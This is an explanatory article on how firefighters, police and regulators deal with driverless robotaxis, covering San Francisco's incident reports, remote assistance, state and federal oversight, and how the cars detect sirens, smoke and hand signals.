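# Protocols between emergency responders and driverless vehicle fleets

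## How an emergency scene works when a car has no driver

Protocols between emergency responders and driverless vehicle fleets are the rules, communication links and working habits that let firefighters, police officers and ambulance crews direct a car with nobody at the wheel. A driverless vehicle drives itself on a public road with no human driver inside; American laws call it an "autonomous vehicle", or AV. These protocols became necessary in cities where companies run the cars as taxis, especially San Francisco. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, has its largest fleet there.

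On an ordinary fire call, a dispatcher sends several engines and a ladder truck, and drivers along the route hear the sirens and pull over. The first crew to arrive looks for a hydrant and runs hose from it, across the lanes if the hydrant is on the far side of the road. Police or parking control officers stand at the nearest corners and direct traffic away. One officer, the incident commander, controls the whole scene, including where the engines stand, which streets close, and who enters the building. All of this depends on passing drivers doing roughly what the responders want within a few seconds.

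In August 2023, San Francisco's fire, police and transport agencies told the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates paid passenger services, that human traffic control is essential to the fire department's work. They warned that a fire can double in size in one minute (Nicholson, Luttropp and colleagues, 2023, *CPUC Status Conference*). They also listed duties that state law already puts on motorists. A vehicle must yield to an emergency vehicle approaching with lights and siren, and a human driver who fails to yield pays $490 and receives a point on their licence. A vehicle may not stop in an intersection, on a crosswalk or within 15 feet of a fire station driveway, and it may not run over a fire hose in use.

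### What responders ask of a driver

The law covers only part of what happens at an emergency scene. Responders and drivers work out much of the rest with a look or a few words, and a driverless vehicle needs equipment, software or staff to replace each of these exchanges.

| What responders need | What a human driver does | What has to replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice us | Hears the siren, sees the lights, recognises a fire or a crash | Sensors, and software that classifies what they detect |
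| Yield | Pulls over and waits | An automated manoeuvre that clears the lane in time |
| Obey a gesture | Reads a raised palm or a wave, and meets the officer's eye | Software that interprets hand signals, or an electronic message that keeps the fleet away |
| Answer a question | Talks through the window | A voice link in the car, or a telephone line to the company |
| Move the car | Reverses, or hands over the keys | A new instruction from remote staff, a responder at the controls, or a tow |
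| Give a name | Shows a licence | A company that holds the permit and answers for the car |

Gestures may be the hardest of these to replace. Nicholson and colleagues write that eye contact, simple gestures and conversation at the scene are "much faster than AV substitutes", but they were arguing against a wider rollout at the time and gave no timings for comparison. Timings aren't needed to support another of their points, that an officer directing traffic at an intersection cannot safely leave it to speak to a company's remote staff about a single vehicle. To make the call, the officer would have to stop directing all the other drivers, whom a wave of the arm can reach at once.

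A passenger cannot take the driver's place. California's rules define a passenger as an occupant with no role in operating the vehicle, so a firefighter may find that the person inside can help no more than a bystander. Often the car is empty. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reported from CPUC data that nearly half the miles Waymo drives in California carry no passenger.

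The name of the company responsible for a driverless car matters both during an emergency and afterward. In California, the company that builds or equips the car takes the place of the human driver whom police would otherwise question and cite. The state calls this company the "manufacturer", even if, like Waymo, it fits its technology to vehicles that another firm assembled.

### Why a safe stop can block a fire engine

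An automated driving system takes the driver's place. It consists of hardware and software that together can perform the whole "dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, a set of California Department of Motor Vehicles rules whose definitions also apply to commercial service, defines that task as including steering, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling, but not strategic choices such as the destination. Each system also has an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions its developers designed it for, such as particular kinds of road, weather or times of day.

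A driverless car needs a fallback when a failure prevents the system from driving reliably or when the car leaves its design domain. With no human in the driver's seat to take over, the system itself must bring the car to a minimal risk condition. The California DMV defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue.

That definition is based only on crash risk and doesn't cover where the car stops or who else needs the lane. A car that stops in thick smoke has probably done what is safest for its passengers, since driving on blind would be more dangerous. But on a narrow street with cars parked along both kerbs, the same stop blocks a fire engine behind it. A human driver who stopped there would usually edge forward or reverse once a firefighter shouted.

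A car can also stop when it loses communications. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a March 2026 report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that several developers design their vehicles to seek a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling to the side of the road, when the vehicles cannot reach remote staff in time. The senator's staff pointed out that this assumes the car can get to the roadside without remote guidance.

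Other cars fail in the opposite way and keep going. In July 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, told developers that driverless vehicles had driven directly into active emergency scenes and had failed to respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. NHTSA (2026) rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the failure a "functional insufficiency", a safety engineering term for a design that falls short of what driving requires even if every component works as built. The developer therefore has to change what the system can recognise or how it responds. A rule that favours stopping would not be enough, because a car already among the hoses has to drive away.

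### Remote assistants and remote drivers

The person a responder reaches at the company by voice link or telephone usually cannot drive the car, though the responder may assume otherwise. The California DMV distinguishes remote assistants from remote drivers. A remote assistant gives the vehicle information, advice or a revised goal when it meets a situation it cannot manage, and can also alert it that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. A remote driver performs some or all of the driving in real time, including steering, braking and accelerating. The state's first rules for driverless testing, the 2018 *Autonomous Vehicles Order to Adopt*, used one term, "remote operator", for a person who monitored the vehicle, could talk to its occupants and might or might not be able to drive it.

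A remote assistant can propose a path around a fire engine, but the automated driving system still has to carry it out. Waymo told the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey that its system can reject such suggestions, and all seven companies said that theirs would ignore dangerous advice. This protects passengers against a mistaken or outdated instruction, but it also means that a car can stay in a firefighter's way even after the remote assistant agrees to move it. The protection has failed at least once. Federal crash investigators found that a Waymo vehicle illegally passed a school bus after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. Tesla gives its remote staff more control, letting them drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

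Distance adds a short delay, but at a fire this matters much less than whether an assistant is free to answer. Waymo reported a one-way lag of 150 milliseconds between its cars and assistants in the United States, and 250 milliseconds for assistants overseas, who make up half of the workforce. The senator's staff cited research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but nobody has established an equivalent limit for advice.

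The number of remote assistants on duty therefore matters. Waymo had about 70 on duty worldwide at any time for some 3,000 robotaxis, or about one for every 43 cars, as reported in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That may be enough when cars need help at different times but too few when one event stops many at once. Outsiders cannot calculate the limit because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their cars send requests for help. A TechCrunch investigation found at least six emergencies up to March 2026 in which first responders had to take physical control of Waymo cars themselves, according to The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* (2026).

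### Who has authority over the fleets

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gives companies permission to run autonomous vehicles on the road. A company first tests with a safety driver, then without one, and then applies to deploy its vehicles commercially. For ordinary cars, the department requires 50,000 miles of testing at each phase, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the applicant must also certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside their design domain and describe a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk.

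After granting a permit, the DMV can still restrict the size of a company's fleet and the places, speeds and weather in which it operates. On 17 November 2026, it ordered Waymo off California's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard", which in the DMV's rules means a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue until an investigation is complete. Waymo linked the order to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101, according to KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026).

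To carry paying passengers, a robotaxi company that already holds a DMV deployment permit needs a second permission from the CPUC, which treats it as a charter-party carrier, the legal category for businesses that hire out a vehicle with a driver. In July 2026 three companies held the DMV permit, but only Waymo had the CPUC's authority to operate commercially without drivers, according to the Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246* (2026), an analysis written for state legislators. The CPUC requires a passenger safety plan and quarterly reports on matters such as trip locations, wheelchair access and miles travelled. The committee's list of what those reports contain does not include interference with firefighters.

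NHTSA regulates vehicles through national safety standards, exemptions from those standards, and recalls. It does not issue city taxi permits. *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the statement that accompanied NHTSA's July letter, reported that the agency had begun developing performance standards for automated driving and drafting new safety guidance. Until those exist, NHTSA must rely on its general powers over unsafe vehicles. In the letter, it told developers to expect meetings by the end of the month and threatened enforcement against those that left significant safety concerns unaddressed, but it set no specific penalty.

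San Francisco cannot decide how many driverless cars may operate on its streets or when. The state decides whether the fleet should grow, although the city maintains the streets, sends the fire engines and uses its own crews to deal with cars that stop in the wrong place. SB 915, a 2024 bill, would have required driverless passenger services to get a city's authorisation before operating there, but it never left the Assembly's transportation committee. Local officials have narrower powers. City attorneys can prosecute certain offences connected with charter-party carriers, and the 2026 DMV rules let emergency officials order fleets out of a danger area.

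### The fleets in late 2026

In September 2026, Waymo had more than 1,200 cars across more than 330 square miles of the San Francisco region, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) relayed these numbers from Bloomberg and put the national total at 3,800 or more. Waymo had just opened to the public in Denver, San Diego and Tampa, which brought its service to 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Tesla was selling driverless rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston and Miami, according to *Waymo机器人出租车扩张加速 覆盖14城领先特斯拉* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网.

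Hubbard found that Waymo completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, or about 51,000 a day. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026), citing the news site Semafor, reports that the company had roughly 4,000 cars by October and planned to have 8,000 by the end of 2026 and 20,000 by the end of 2027. If each car kept getting in responders' way as often as before, a fleet five times as large would do so about five times as often.

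The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicles Final Statement of Reasons* (2018) explains the state's first rules for testing without a driver, which date from early that year. San Francisco officials complained to the CPUC in August 2023, but it still allowed Waymo and Cruise, then owned by General Motors, to expand. That October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. In 2024 the legislature passed AB 1777, which requires manufacturers to provide an emergency telephone line and a voice link in each car by July 2026. A blackout in December 2025 left Waymo cars stopped in San Francisco's streets. The DMV adopted its new rules on 28 April 2026, and their emergency response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*. NHTSA sent its letter a week later, and the DMV issued its freeway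 order in November.

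## What San Francisco's firefighters reported

The San Francisco Fire Department's written record of trouble with driverless cars begins on 5 April 2022. Shortly after four in the morning, Engine 12 was on its way to a fire, lights and siren on, when it came up behind a garbage truck stopped in its lane. The crew would normally have driven around it, but a driverless Cruise car came up the opposite lane and stopped beside the truck, blocking the street. The garbage collector ran back and moved the truck, and the engine continued to the fire.

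That account is the earliest of nearly 60 that San Francisco (2023) attached to an August 2023 motion asking the CPUC to put its approval of Cruise's expansion on hold. Crews at first used a general form headed "Unusual Occurrence", but they filed so many that the department introduced a separate "Autonomous Vehicle Incident" report on 5 June 2023. The local news site Mission Local (2023) counted 55 reports by 8 August and wrote that the vast majority dated from May or later. About two-thirds of the forms in the city's motion describe incidents from that period. Roughly a third of the incidents involved a Waymo car, and nearly all the rest involved a Cruise car.

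By 11 September the fire department's total had passed 75, according to San Francisco's (2023) application to the CPUC for a rehearing. These reports are a small part of a larger log, in which the city recorded almost 600 incidents of all kinds involving driverless cars between June 2022 and June 2023, including blocked buses and cars that drove into roadworks. Most of the reports in the log came from members of the public and city staff who happened to see an incident.

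### Five kinds of interference

At a CPUC hearing on 7 August, Nicholson and colleagues sorted the fire department's reports into five types. The reports described cars that obstructed crews on their way to an emergency, blocked a fire station, intruded on an operation, hit or nearly hit people or equipment, or drove unpredictably close to a scene.

Driverless cars that blocked crews on the way to a call often did so on narrow streets. On the evening of 15 June 2023, the crew of Rescue 2 was answering a police request for medical help when a Waymo car stopped in front of them on Julian Avenue. Its three passengers got out, but the car still blocked the road. The crew backed down the street and took another route, which delayed them by about four minutes. In April, a Waymo employee told the crew of Truck 11 over the car's speaker that he understood the instruction to move, but the car did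 not move. The crew had to reverse and find another street wide enough for their ladder truck.

Waymo cars blocked Engine 2 inside its own station twice in three days. On 5 June it took more than two minutes to clear the driveway. On 7 June, when the crew had a call about a person who had fallen, it took more than eight. Deputy Chief Darius Luttropp, who ran the reporting system, said in a sworn statement submitted with the city's motion that when a car traps a fire engine, the department commonly sends a replacement, which almost always has farther to travel.

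In a typical intrusion on 5 August, a Waymo car drove into the scene of a car fire outside the Legion of Honor, an art museum, and stopped between the burning car and the fire engine. Firefighters had to carry a hose full of pressurized water around the Waymo while they fought the fire. Members of a ladder truck's crew eventually put the Waymo into manual mode and drove it away.

Physical contact was rarer. On 9 May, during a drill outside Station 2, a Cruise car ran over several lengths of hose and damaged two fittings that let a crew run several smaller hoses at once. A senior officer put the damage at several thousand dollars. Luttropp said that at a real fire, an empty hose could catch in a car's wheel and sweep firefighters off their feet, and a full one could burst and cut off the water. He knew of a San Francisco firefighter who had suffered a traumatic brain injury in this way, although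 the car was not autonomous.

The fifth category, unpredictable driving, covers cars that hit nothing but that crews had to watch. On 6 August a Cruise car stopped behind an engine at a building alarm on Waller Street, then repeatedly reversed and moved forward. The ladder truck that arrived next could not get into its proper position.

The most dangerous case in the file may be one from 14 July. Truck 5 arrived before dawn at an apartment building on Post Street, where fire was coming out of a top-floor window. As far as the officer knew, every apartment was occupied. A Cruise car had stopped in the middle of the road with its hazard lights on, blocking both places where the crew could have raised the truck's ladder. The crew waited 30 seconds, then parked on the far side of the street and went to work without the ladder. The officer did not record whether anyone inside had needed it.

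None of the reports up to 11 August describes an injury caused by a driverless car. In its first article on the reports, published that May, Mission Local (2023) attributed the lack of injuries to a series of lucky breaks, and luck certainly played a part. In April, a Cruise car blocked an engine bringing water to a building on Geary Boulevard, but the call turned out to be a false alarm. A driverless car trapped Engine 36 in its station in May, and a chief cancelled the call before the crew could get out.

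### The disputed ambulance delay

Only one case linked driverless cars to a death, and Cruise had good evidence against the fire department's account of it. On 14 August 2023, four days after the CPUC let both companies expand, a car struck a person in the South of Market neighbourhood. According to a department report, two Cruise cars had stopped in the two right-hand lanes of a four-lane, one-way street, and someone had to move a police vehicle out of another lane before the ambulance could leave. The patient died 20 to 30 minutes after reaching hospital, according to The New York Times' *Driverless Taxis Blocked Ambulance in Fatal Accident, San Francisco Fire Dept. Says* (2023). Forbes obtained the two department reports on the incident. One described the Cruise cars as blocking the "only open lanes", according to Silicon Republic's *US reports claim Cruise robotaxis delayed ambulance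 at fatal accident* (2023).

Cruise denied any delay and showed The New York Times video from its cars. In the footage, one of the two cars drove off before the crew had loaded the patient. The other stayed in the right-hand lane, but other vehicles, including a second ambulance, passed it on the right. The patient's ambulance drove past the stopped car about 90 seconds after loading. Fire Chief Jeanine Nicholson replied that seconds matter and that the problem had been getting to the patient, whereas the report had described a blocked departure.

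Cruise chose what to show, so the video is not neutral evidence, but it makes it hard to argue that the cars trapped the ambulance. The department offered no comparable evidence that the cars had changed the patient's chances. The AI Incident Database, an online archive that reprints the newspaper's article, now lists the case under a heading stating that later reports cleared Cruise of fault. The two cars may have left crews less room to work and delayed them by a few seconds, but the case does not support a stronger claim.

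It also shows the limits of the other reports, since each comes from a witness who was busy with something more urgent. Video from the cars could presumably confirm or correct many of them in the same way.

### How far the count can be trusted

From April 2022, the department told crews to file a report whenever an autonomous vehicle changed what they would normally have done or seemed dangerous. An officer filled in the form, usually after the emergency was over, and senior officers reviewed it before it reached the deputy chief. Luttropp swore that he had read every one. The forms usually give a time and place, and many include a licence plate or the number of the emergency call, so they are much stronger evidence than hearsay. But each crew judged for itself whether an incident met the criteria for a report.

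Luttropp believed the total was too low, because firefighters often go straight from one emergency to another. One fire officer apologised for reporting an incident six days late, having forgotten about it while dealing with a broken sprinkler. Only firefighters could use the form, so it also missed what police officers saw. Police body camera footage revealed one of the best-known cases, in which a Waymo car crept towards a charged hose after a fatal explosion in the Sunset District in February 2023.

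Other features of the file raise the count. Four incidents appear twice in the city's motion. About ten took place during drills, equipment checks or routine trips, such as a truck backing into its station. One report involves a Cruise car that was not driverless. The man in the driver's seat waved and smiled at the crew of a ladder truck but did not move out of their way.

The steep rise from the spring of 2023 is harder to interpret, because the forms alone don't show how much of it came from better reporting and how much from worse interference. On 26 April a senior officer noted on one report that many more incidents were going unrecorded, and that battalion chiefs should make sure their crews reported them. Some of the increase in the following weeks must have come from that note. The fleets were also changing. A veteran firefighter told Mission Local that the cars used to run only after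 two in the morning, when traffic was light and crews could go around them, but now ran in the daytime too.

The department also did not compare its number of reports with the number of emergency calls or the amount of driving. Other city figures allow a rough comparison with calls. The fire department receives 507 calls on an average day, according to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). If it was about as busy in 2023, it answered about 110,000 calls between January and early August. Its crews filed about 50 reports in that time, or one for every 2,200 calls, which makes interference look rare.

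Yet there were also very few driverless cars. SFCTA's *San Francisco's Experience with Driverless AVs* (2023), a briefing from the county transportation authority, estimated that Cruise and Waymo accounted for 0.2% of miles driven in the city in the year to November 2022. If every other vehicle had obstructed firefighters as often per mile, crews would have met more than 100 obstructions a day, or over one for every five calls. But the fleets grew in 2023. If their share had reached 1%, the same calculation would give only about 23 a day, and human drivers may well cause that many.

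Nobody knows whether driverless cars cause more obstructions than human drivers do, because the department kept no such file on human drivers, who also block streets. In one report from March 2023, two Cruise cars blocked a ladder truck on Geary Street partly because people had double-parked along the other side. In firefighters' experience, people are easier to move. Luttropp swore that human drivers "almost always listen" when a crew tells them to pull over. That is credible, and the garbage collector in the first report is an example, but it concerns only how quickly an obstruction ends.

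The companies had better data but released little of it. At the August hearing they gave figures for "vehicle retrieval events", which appear to be cases where staff had to go and collect a car. Cruise had counted 177, with an average response time of 14 minutes, and Waymo 58, with an average of 10. The city's lawyers pointed out that neither company had explained when it started timing a response. The figures also left out cars that remote staff got moving again, and did not show how many of the stops had delayed an emergency crew. In the public version of papers Cruise had given to NHTSA, the number and duration of unexpected stops were blacked out.

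Regulators required companies to report crashes, but not obstructions. In September 2023 two members of Congress, Kevin Mullin and Nancy Pelosi, asked NHTSA to start collecting data on retrievals, blocked lanes and interference with emergency crews. Waymo replied that it already went beyond its reporting requirements, and Cruise that it followed them, according to Office of Rep. Kevin Mullin's *Bay Area Lawmakers Want Cruise and Waymo To Turn Over Safety Data* (2023). Both companies could have been telling the truth without giving the city any information about obstructed fire engines.

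### What a low crash rate leaves out

The companies' best answer was that their cars crash less often than human drivers do. At the August hearing, Cruise executive Prashanthi Rao Raman testified that the company's cars had driven more than 3 million miles safely, most of them unnoticed, according to Kerr's *Why police and firefighters in San Francisco are complaining about driverless cars*. She also argued that they were safer than cars with human drivers. Waymo told reporters that it had had no collisions with pedestrians or cyclists in its first million miles without a driver.

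City officials accepted part of this. The SFCTA briefing listed reasons for optimism, including that cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) should together perceive more than a person can, and that the cars keep to the speed limit. The city's main objection at the time was statistical. Its motion cited the engineer Philip Koopman, who had testified that human drivers go about 100 million miles between fatal crashes, so a few million miles could prove nothing about deaths. That objection has since weakened, because even if rides average only two miles, Waymo's California passengers now travel about as far in a month as Cruise had driven in total by the 2023 hearing.

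Even if driverless cars do crash far less often than people, the firefighters' complaint would still stand, because crash rates do not measure obstruction. The Waymo car on Julian Avenue hit nobody, so the four minutes that Rescue 2 lost do not appear in crash statistics. If a patient dies after a delay like that, the official cause of death will be the original illness or injury. A company can even improve its crash record by making its cars quicker to stop when they are unsure, which is the behavior firefighters were complaining about.

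An average also doesn't show how bad the worst days were. The fire department's file has four reports from the worst day, 21 March 2023, when a windstorm brought down a record number of trees. Two Cruise cars drove through caution tape that day and dragged a fallen overhead wire up Clay Street, after transit staff had cut the power. Human drivers make different mistakes in storms, but all the cars in a fleet run the same software. If one car mishandles a situation, the rest are likely to mishandle it at the same time, possibly when the fire department is busiest.

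Ambulances and fire engines attend crashes, so a fleet that crashes less should spare them some calls. In the long run, this might save more lives than are lost because of blocked streets. This is a fair point in the companies' favor, though neither side made much of it. Testing it would require comparing the harm from delays with the harm from crashes avoided, and in 2023 regulators had figures for crashes but none for delays.

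### The record since 2023

The number of incidents fell after Cruise took its cars off the road in late 2023. *Driverless car chaos in SF is on the decline*, a short news item based on fire department data given to the San Francisco Chronicle, attributed most of the drop to Cruise's absence. That explanation fits the 2023 file, in which Cruise cars were responsible for well over half of the incidents. The drop is weak evidence of whether Waymo's cars had become better at keeping out of the way.

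Driverless cars continued to obstruct emergency crews after Cruise left. During a blackout on 20 December 2025, the city received reports of 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. About a fifth of the 42 reports mentioned emergency services. Fire department dispatch records show that Waymo cars obstructed crews three times that day. SFMTA told the CPUC that in one of these cases a stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, ten times as long as the delay on Julian Avenue.

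The 2023 series came from forms on which firefighters recorded a crew's judgement that something had gone wrong. The city compiled the 2025 total from calls to its 911 and 311 lines, fire department leaders and transit operators, so it does not continue that series. The blackout provided a rare check on how much such a total misses. Waymo disclosed that its cars in the affected area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes between noon and 11 p.m., or about 38 for every incident in the city's count. Many of these stops probably bothered nobody, and the periods covered by the two counts differ by a few hours. Even so, people evidently report only a small fraction of what happens, and perhaps an even smaller one during a disaster, when city staff have more urgent work. The city still cannot tell which stops mattered, because Waymo has claimed confidentiality for their locations and durations.

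KQED (2026) reported in July that Waymo cars had caused a "traffic meltdown" during San Francisco's Fourth of July celebrations. Mayor Daniel Lurie asked the state for new standards, including a requirement that fleets prove they can cope with large crowds and unusual traffic.

National counts are even less complete. TechCrunch's total of six emergencies in which responders had to take over a Waymo car is best read as a minimum. On the day of the blackout alone, San Francisco responders recorded at least four incidents in which they moved stranded cars, though some of those cars were delaying buses or ordinary traffic rather than an emergency crew.

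## How the car recognises sirens, scenes and hand signals

The first defence against incidents like these is the car's own software, which has to detect an emergency and move the car clear of it before anyone at the scene sends a message or makes a call. Engineers have worked for years on the simplest case, a siren approaching on an open street. A parked fire engine or an officer waving in the road is harder to respond to.

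### From the first siren to the kerb

When a fire engine is two blocks behind a driverless car and hidden by a bus, the car first detects it by sound. Its microphones pick up the siren, and software separates it from traffic noise by its pattern of changing pitch. The sound reaches each microphone at a slightly different moment, and the software uses this delay to work out the siren's direction. If two microphones are a distance *d* apart and the sound reaches one of them *t* seconds after the other, then sin θ = *ct*/*d*, where θ is the siren's angle from straight ahead and *c* is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. With microphones 1.5 metres apart, a siren directly to one side produces a delay of a little over four thousandths of a second.

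A car with only one pair of microphones, left and right, cannot distinguish a siren ahead from one behind, because both can produce the same delay between the microphones. It needs at least one more microphone to do so, and its response depends on the direction. According to Digital Trends' account of Waymo's 2017 tests, the car should pull over for an emergency vehicle coming from behind and yield to one coming from ahead. Digital Trends also reported that Waymo's new sensors picked up sirens twice as far away as its old ones, but a detection distance or a rate of missed sirens cannot be calculated from that comparison. Waymo had worked with the police and fire departments of Chandler, Arizona, and its minivans observed their vehicles by day and night, according to the company's *Recognizing the sights and sounds of emergency vehicles* (2017).

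Sirens can be hard to locate by sound because buildings reflect them, so the car also needs to see the emergency vehicle. Cameras detect flashing lights, while radar and lidar measance distance and speed. *A 360-degree Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection* (2026) argues for using both sound and sight because some emergency vehicles run without a siren and others are audible before they come into view. Its detector recognises only blue lights, so it would be of little use for California's fire engines, which carry red ones.

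Researchers have studied hearing less than sight. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) observes that driving datasets overwhelmingly favour cameras, lidar and radar, so the software learns little about shouted warnings or the sirens of hidden vehicles. Companies that make their own siren recordings, as Waymo did in Chandler, may have partly filled this gap.

Once the software has located an emergency vehicle, it has to predict where that vehicle and the cars around it will go next. *SIREN-Bench* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested nine prediction methods on seven simulated encounters, including an emergency vehicle squeezing between two queues and another crossing a junction against a red light. The crudest method, which assumed that every vehicle would keep its current speed and direction, was the most accurate on average. Its predictions were off by an average of 1.44 metres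 over five seconds, and by 3.73 metres at the end, which is about the width of a traffic lane. The best trained model was off by 1.88 metres on average. Most methods did worst when an emergency vehicle went through a stop sign among crossing traffic.

Zhu and colleagues used models trained on ordinary traffic and did not retrain them. The results are a warning about such models, but they do not measure any robotaxi's performance. The test used only one simulated episode per encounter, and the simulated sensors were on the emergency vehicle rather than on a car in its way.

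The car then has to choose the appropriate response, which is most of the difficulty. It can pull over, wait where it is, or take another street if the software recognises a blocked road early enough. Waymo's *Scenes from the street, August 2017* (2017) describes a car that stayed put at a green light because an ambulance was approaching from the right. Waymo's *Emergency Response Guide and Law Enforcement Interaction Protocol* (2025) says the company designed its cars to yield "as appropriate" to emergency vehicles, moving or stationary, whichever way they are headed.

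### Parked engines, hoses, tape and smoke

A fire engine moving with its siren on needs other traffic to make room. If it is parked with its lights on, the crew may be treating a patient indoors and have left plenty of space to pass, or the engine may mark the edge of a fire that no car should approach. Human drivers tell the difference from the hoses, the smoke, and where the firefighters are looking.

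Flashing lights behind the car are also ambiguous. According to Waymo's guide, when a police or emergency vehicle flashes its lights from behind, the car will pull over when it finds a safe place. If this is a traffic stop, the car will stay there until the stop is over, and Waymo's staff can ask the officer whether it may leave. Stopping there works if an officer wants to question someone, but not if the lights belong to a ladder truck that needs that space.

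Smaller objects are hard to detect. A hose lies almost flat on the road, especially when empty. Caution tape is so thin that few of a lidar's laser pulses hit it, and it moves in the wind. A flare is a small bright point that can look like a brake light or a reflection on camera. The software also has to ignore harmless litter so that the car doesn't brake for every plastic bag, but a system tuned to ignore bags may also ignore tape. Cruise had this problem in the 2023 windstorm, when two of its cars drove through caution tape.

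Sirens, emergency scenes and hand signals are rare in ordinary driving, and a model can be accurate overall without ever predicting rare events. Zhu and colleagues had five vision-language models, which take in both images and text, label 105 simulated videos as normal, near-miss or collision. The most accurate model was right 70% of the time, but its scores show that it labelled every video normal.

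Smoke can hide an emergency even when it is the best sign of one. On 20 June 2026 an empty car belonging to Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reached heavy smoke obscuring a fire scene before crews had put out any cones. The car drove in, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped, according to The Next Web's *Amazon's Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis*. The company's filing in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that a remote employee told the car to reverse, and that responders then put cones across two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt. Zoox recalled its whole fleet of 105 cars, Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reported.

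The missing cones matter because a fire scene is hardest to recognise in its first few minutes, before the crew has had time to mark it, which is also when an intruding car can do the most damage. Zoox updated its software so that its cars can detect and respond to heavy smoke "in certain situations", as the company put it (Quartz, 2026). Zoox said it had found no other event of this kind in its history, but its fleet has only 105 cars, so this is weak evidence that such events are rare.

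### When two rules conflict, and why the car stops

A car that detects everything correctly must still determine which rule takes priority. In December 2025 Waymo recalled its software because cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes set off again while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that Waymo had also built in features to keep its cars from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. Moving out of a bus's way is usually helpful, but not when children are crossing in front of the bus.

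Waymo's cars could also drive at speed into freeway construction zones because the software failed to recognise them or gave too much priority to avoiding another hazard, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (July 2026). The problem continued after that recall. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, counted eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, then three more on 9 November.

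When the software cannot settle such a question, it usually stops the car. A simplified decision rule shows why. Let *p* be the chance that driving on will hurt someone, *H* the weight the developer gives to that harm, and *D* the weight the developer gives to the delay from stopping. The car should stop whenever *p* × *H* is greater than *D*. If the developer counts an injury as 1,000 times worse than a delay, the car will stop whenever the risk exceeds one in a thousand, as it often will at a confusing scene.

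Real planning software weighs many more factors, but the rule shows how the problem for firefighters arises. If *D* counts only the passenger's lost time, the car will stop just as readily with a fire engine behind it as on an empty street. Developers therefore have to make the software recognise when someone urgently needs the lane and raise *D* accordingly. Making the car less likely to stop in every situation would clear more lanes, but it would also send more cars over hoses. Better detection avoids that trade-off by reducing the uncertainty.

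### Reading an officer's hands

An officer's signal outranks the traffic light, so a car that obeys the light can still be breaking the law. Software that learns from recorded driving has trouble picking this up because the two usually agree, as when an officer waves traffic forward on a green light. Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer (2025), in *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?*, point out that such recordings may not let a model learn whether the driver was obeying the officer or the light. Gestures are also meant for particular vehicles. An officer may hold up one palm to stop the nearest car while waving another through with the other hand.

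Bossen and colleagues tested three vision-language models that could run on a single graphics card without an internet connection, which suits use in a car. An actor performed eight short sequences, including "stop", "reverse" and "follow", and the models had to choose the meaning of each from a list. The models' F1 scores, which range from 0 to 1 and penalise both missed gestures and false ones, were between 0.14 and 0.39. The baseline from licensed human drivers was 0.70.

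The test was in some ways easy. The actor stood one or two metres from the camera against a white wall, with no rain, darkness or other pedestrians. Even the human baseline fell well short of 1, which suggests that the gestures, or the scoring, left room for disagreement. The test used only eight videos, and models have improved greatly since early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of what a current system could do. The test also did not include the specialised software in a commercial robotaxi.

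The shortage of training data may be the longer-lasting problem. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, identifies only one public collection of traffic police gestures. It holds 21 videos of people imitating eight Chinese police signals, some of them indoors. Its labels start late to give a model more time to gather evidence, so a model trained on them may also learn to respond late. Bossen and colleagues cite a second collection, with 250 sequences, but it contains only joint positions, not video. They also filmed police directing traffic at a real bicycle race and released 18 unlabelled videos.

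Waymo has far more footage than any university, and it makes stronger claims. Waymo (2024) listed real-time response to first responders' hand signals among the features it had developed with emergency officials in San Francisco and Phoenix. The German testing company TÜV SÜD took part in closed-course trials and confirmed that the cars could recognise officers' instructions, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Leads the Way Again with 1st First Responder Program* (2024). This is good evidence that the cars have the ability, but it does not show how often it works at a dark intersection in the rain, where an officer may be holding a torch and improvising.

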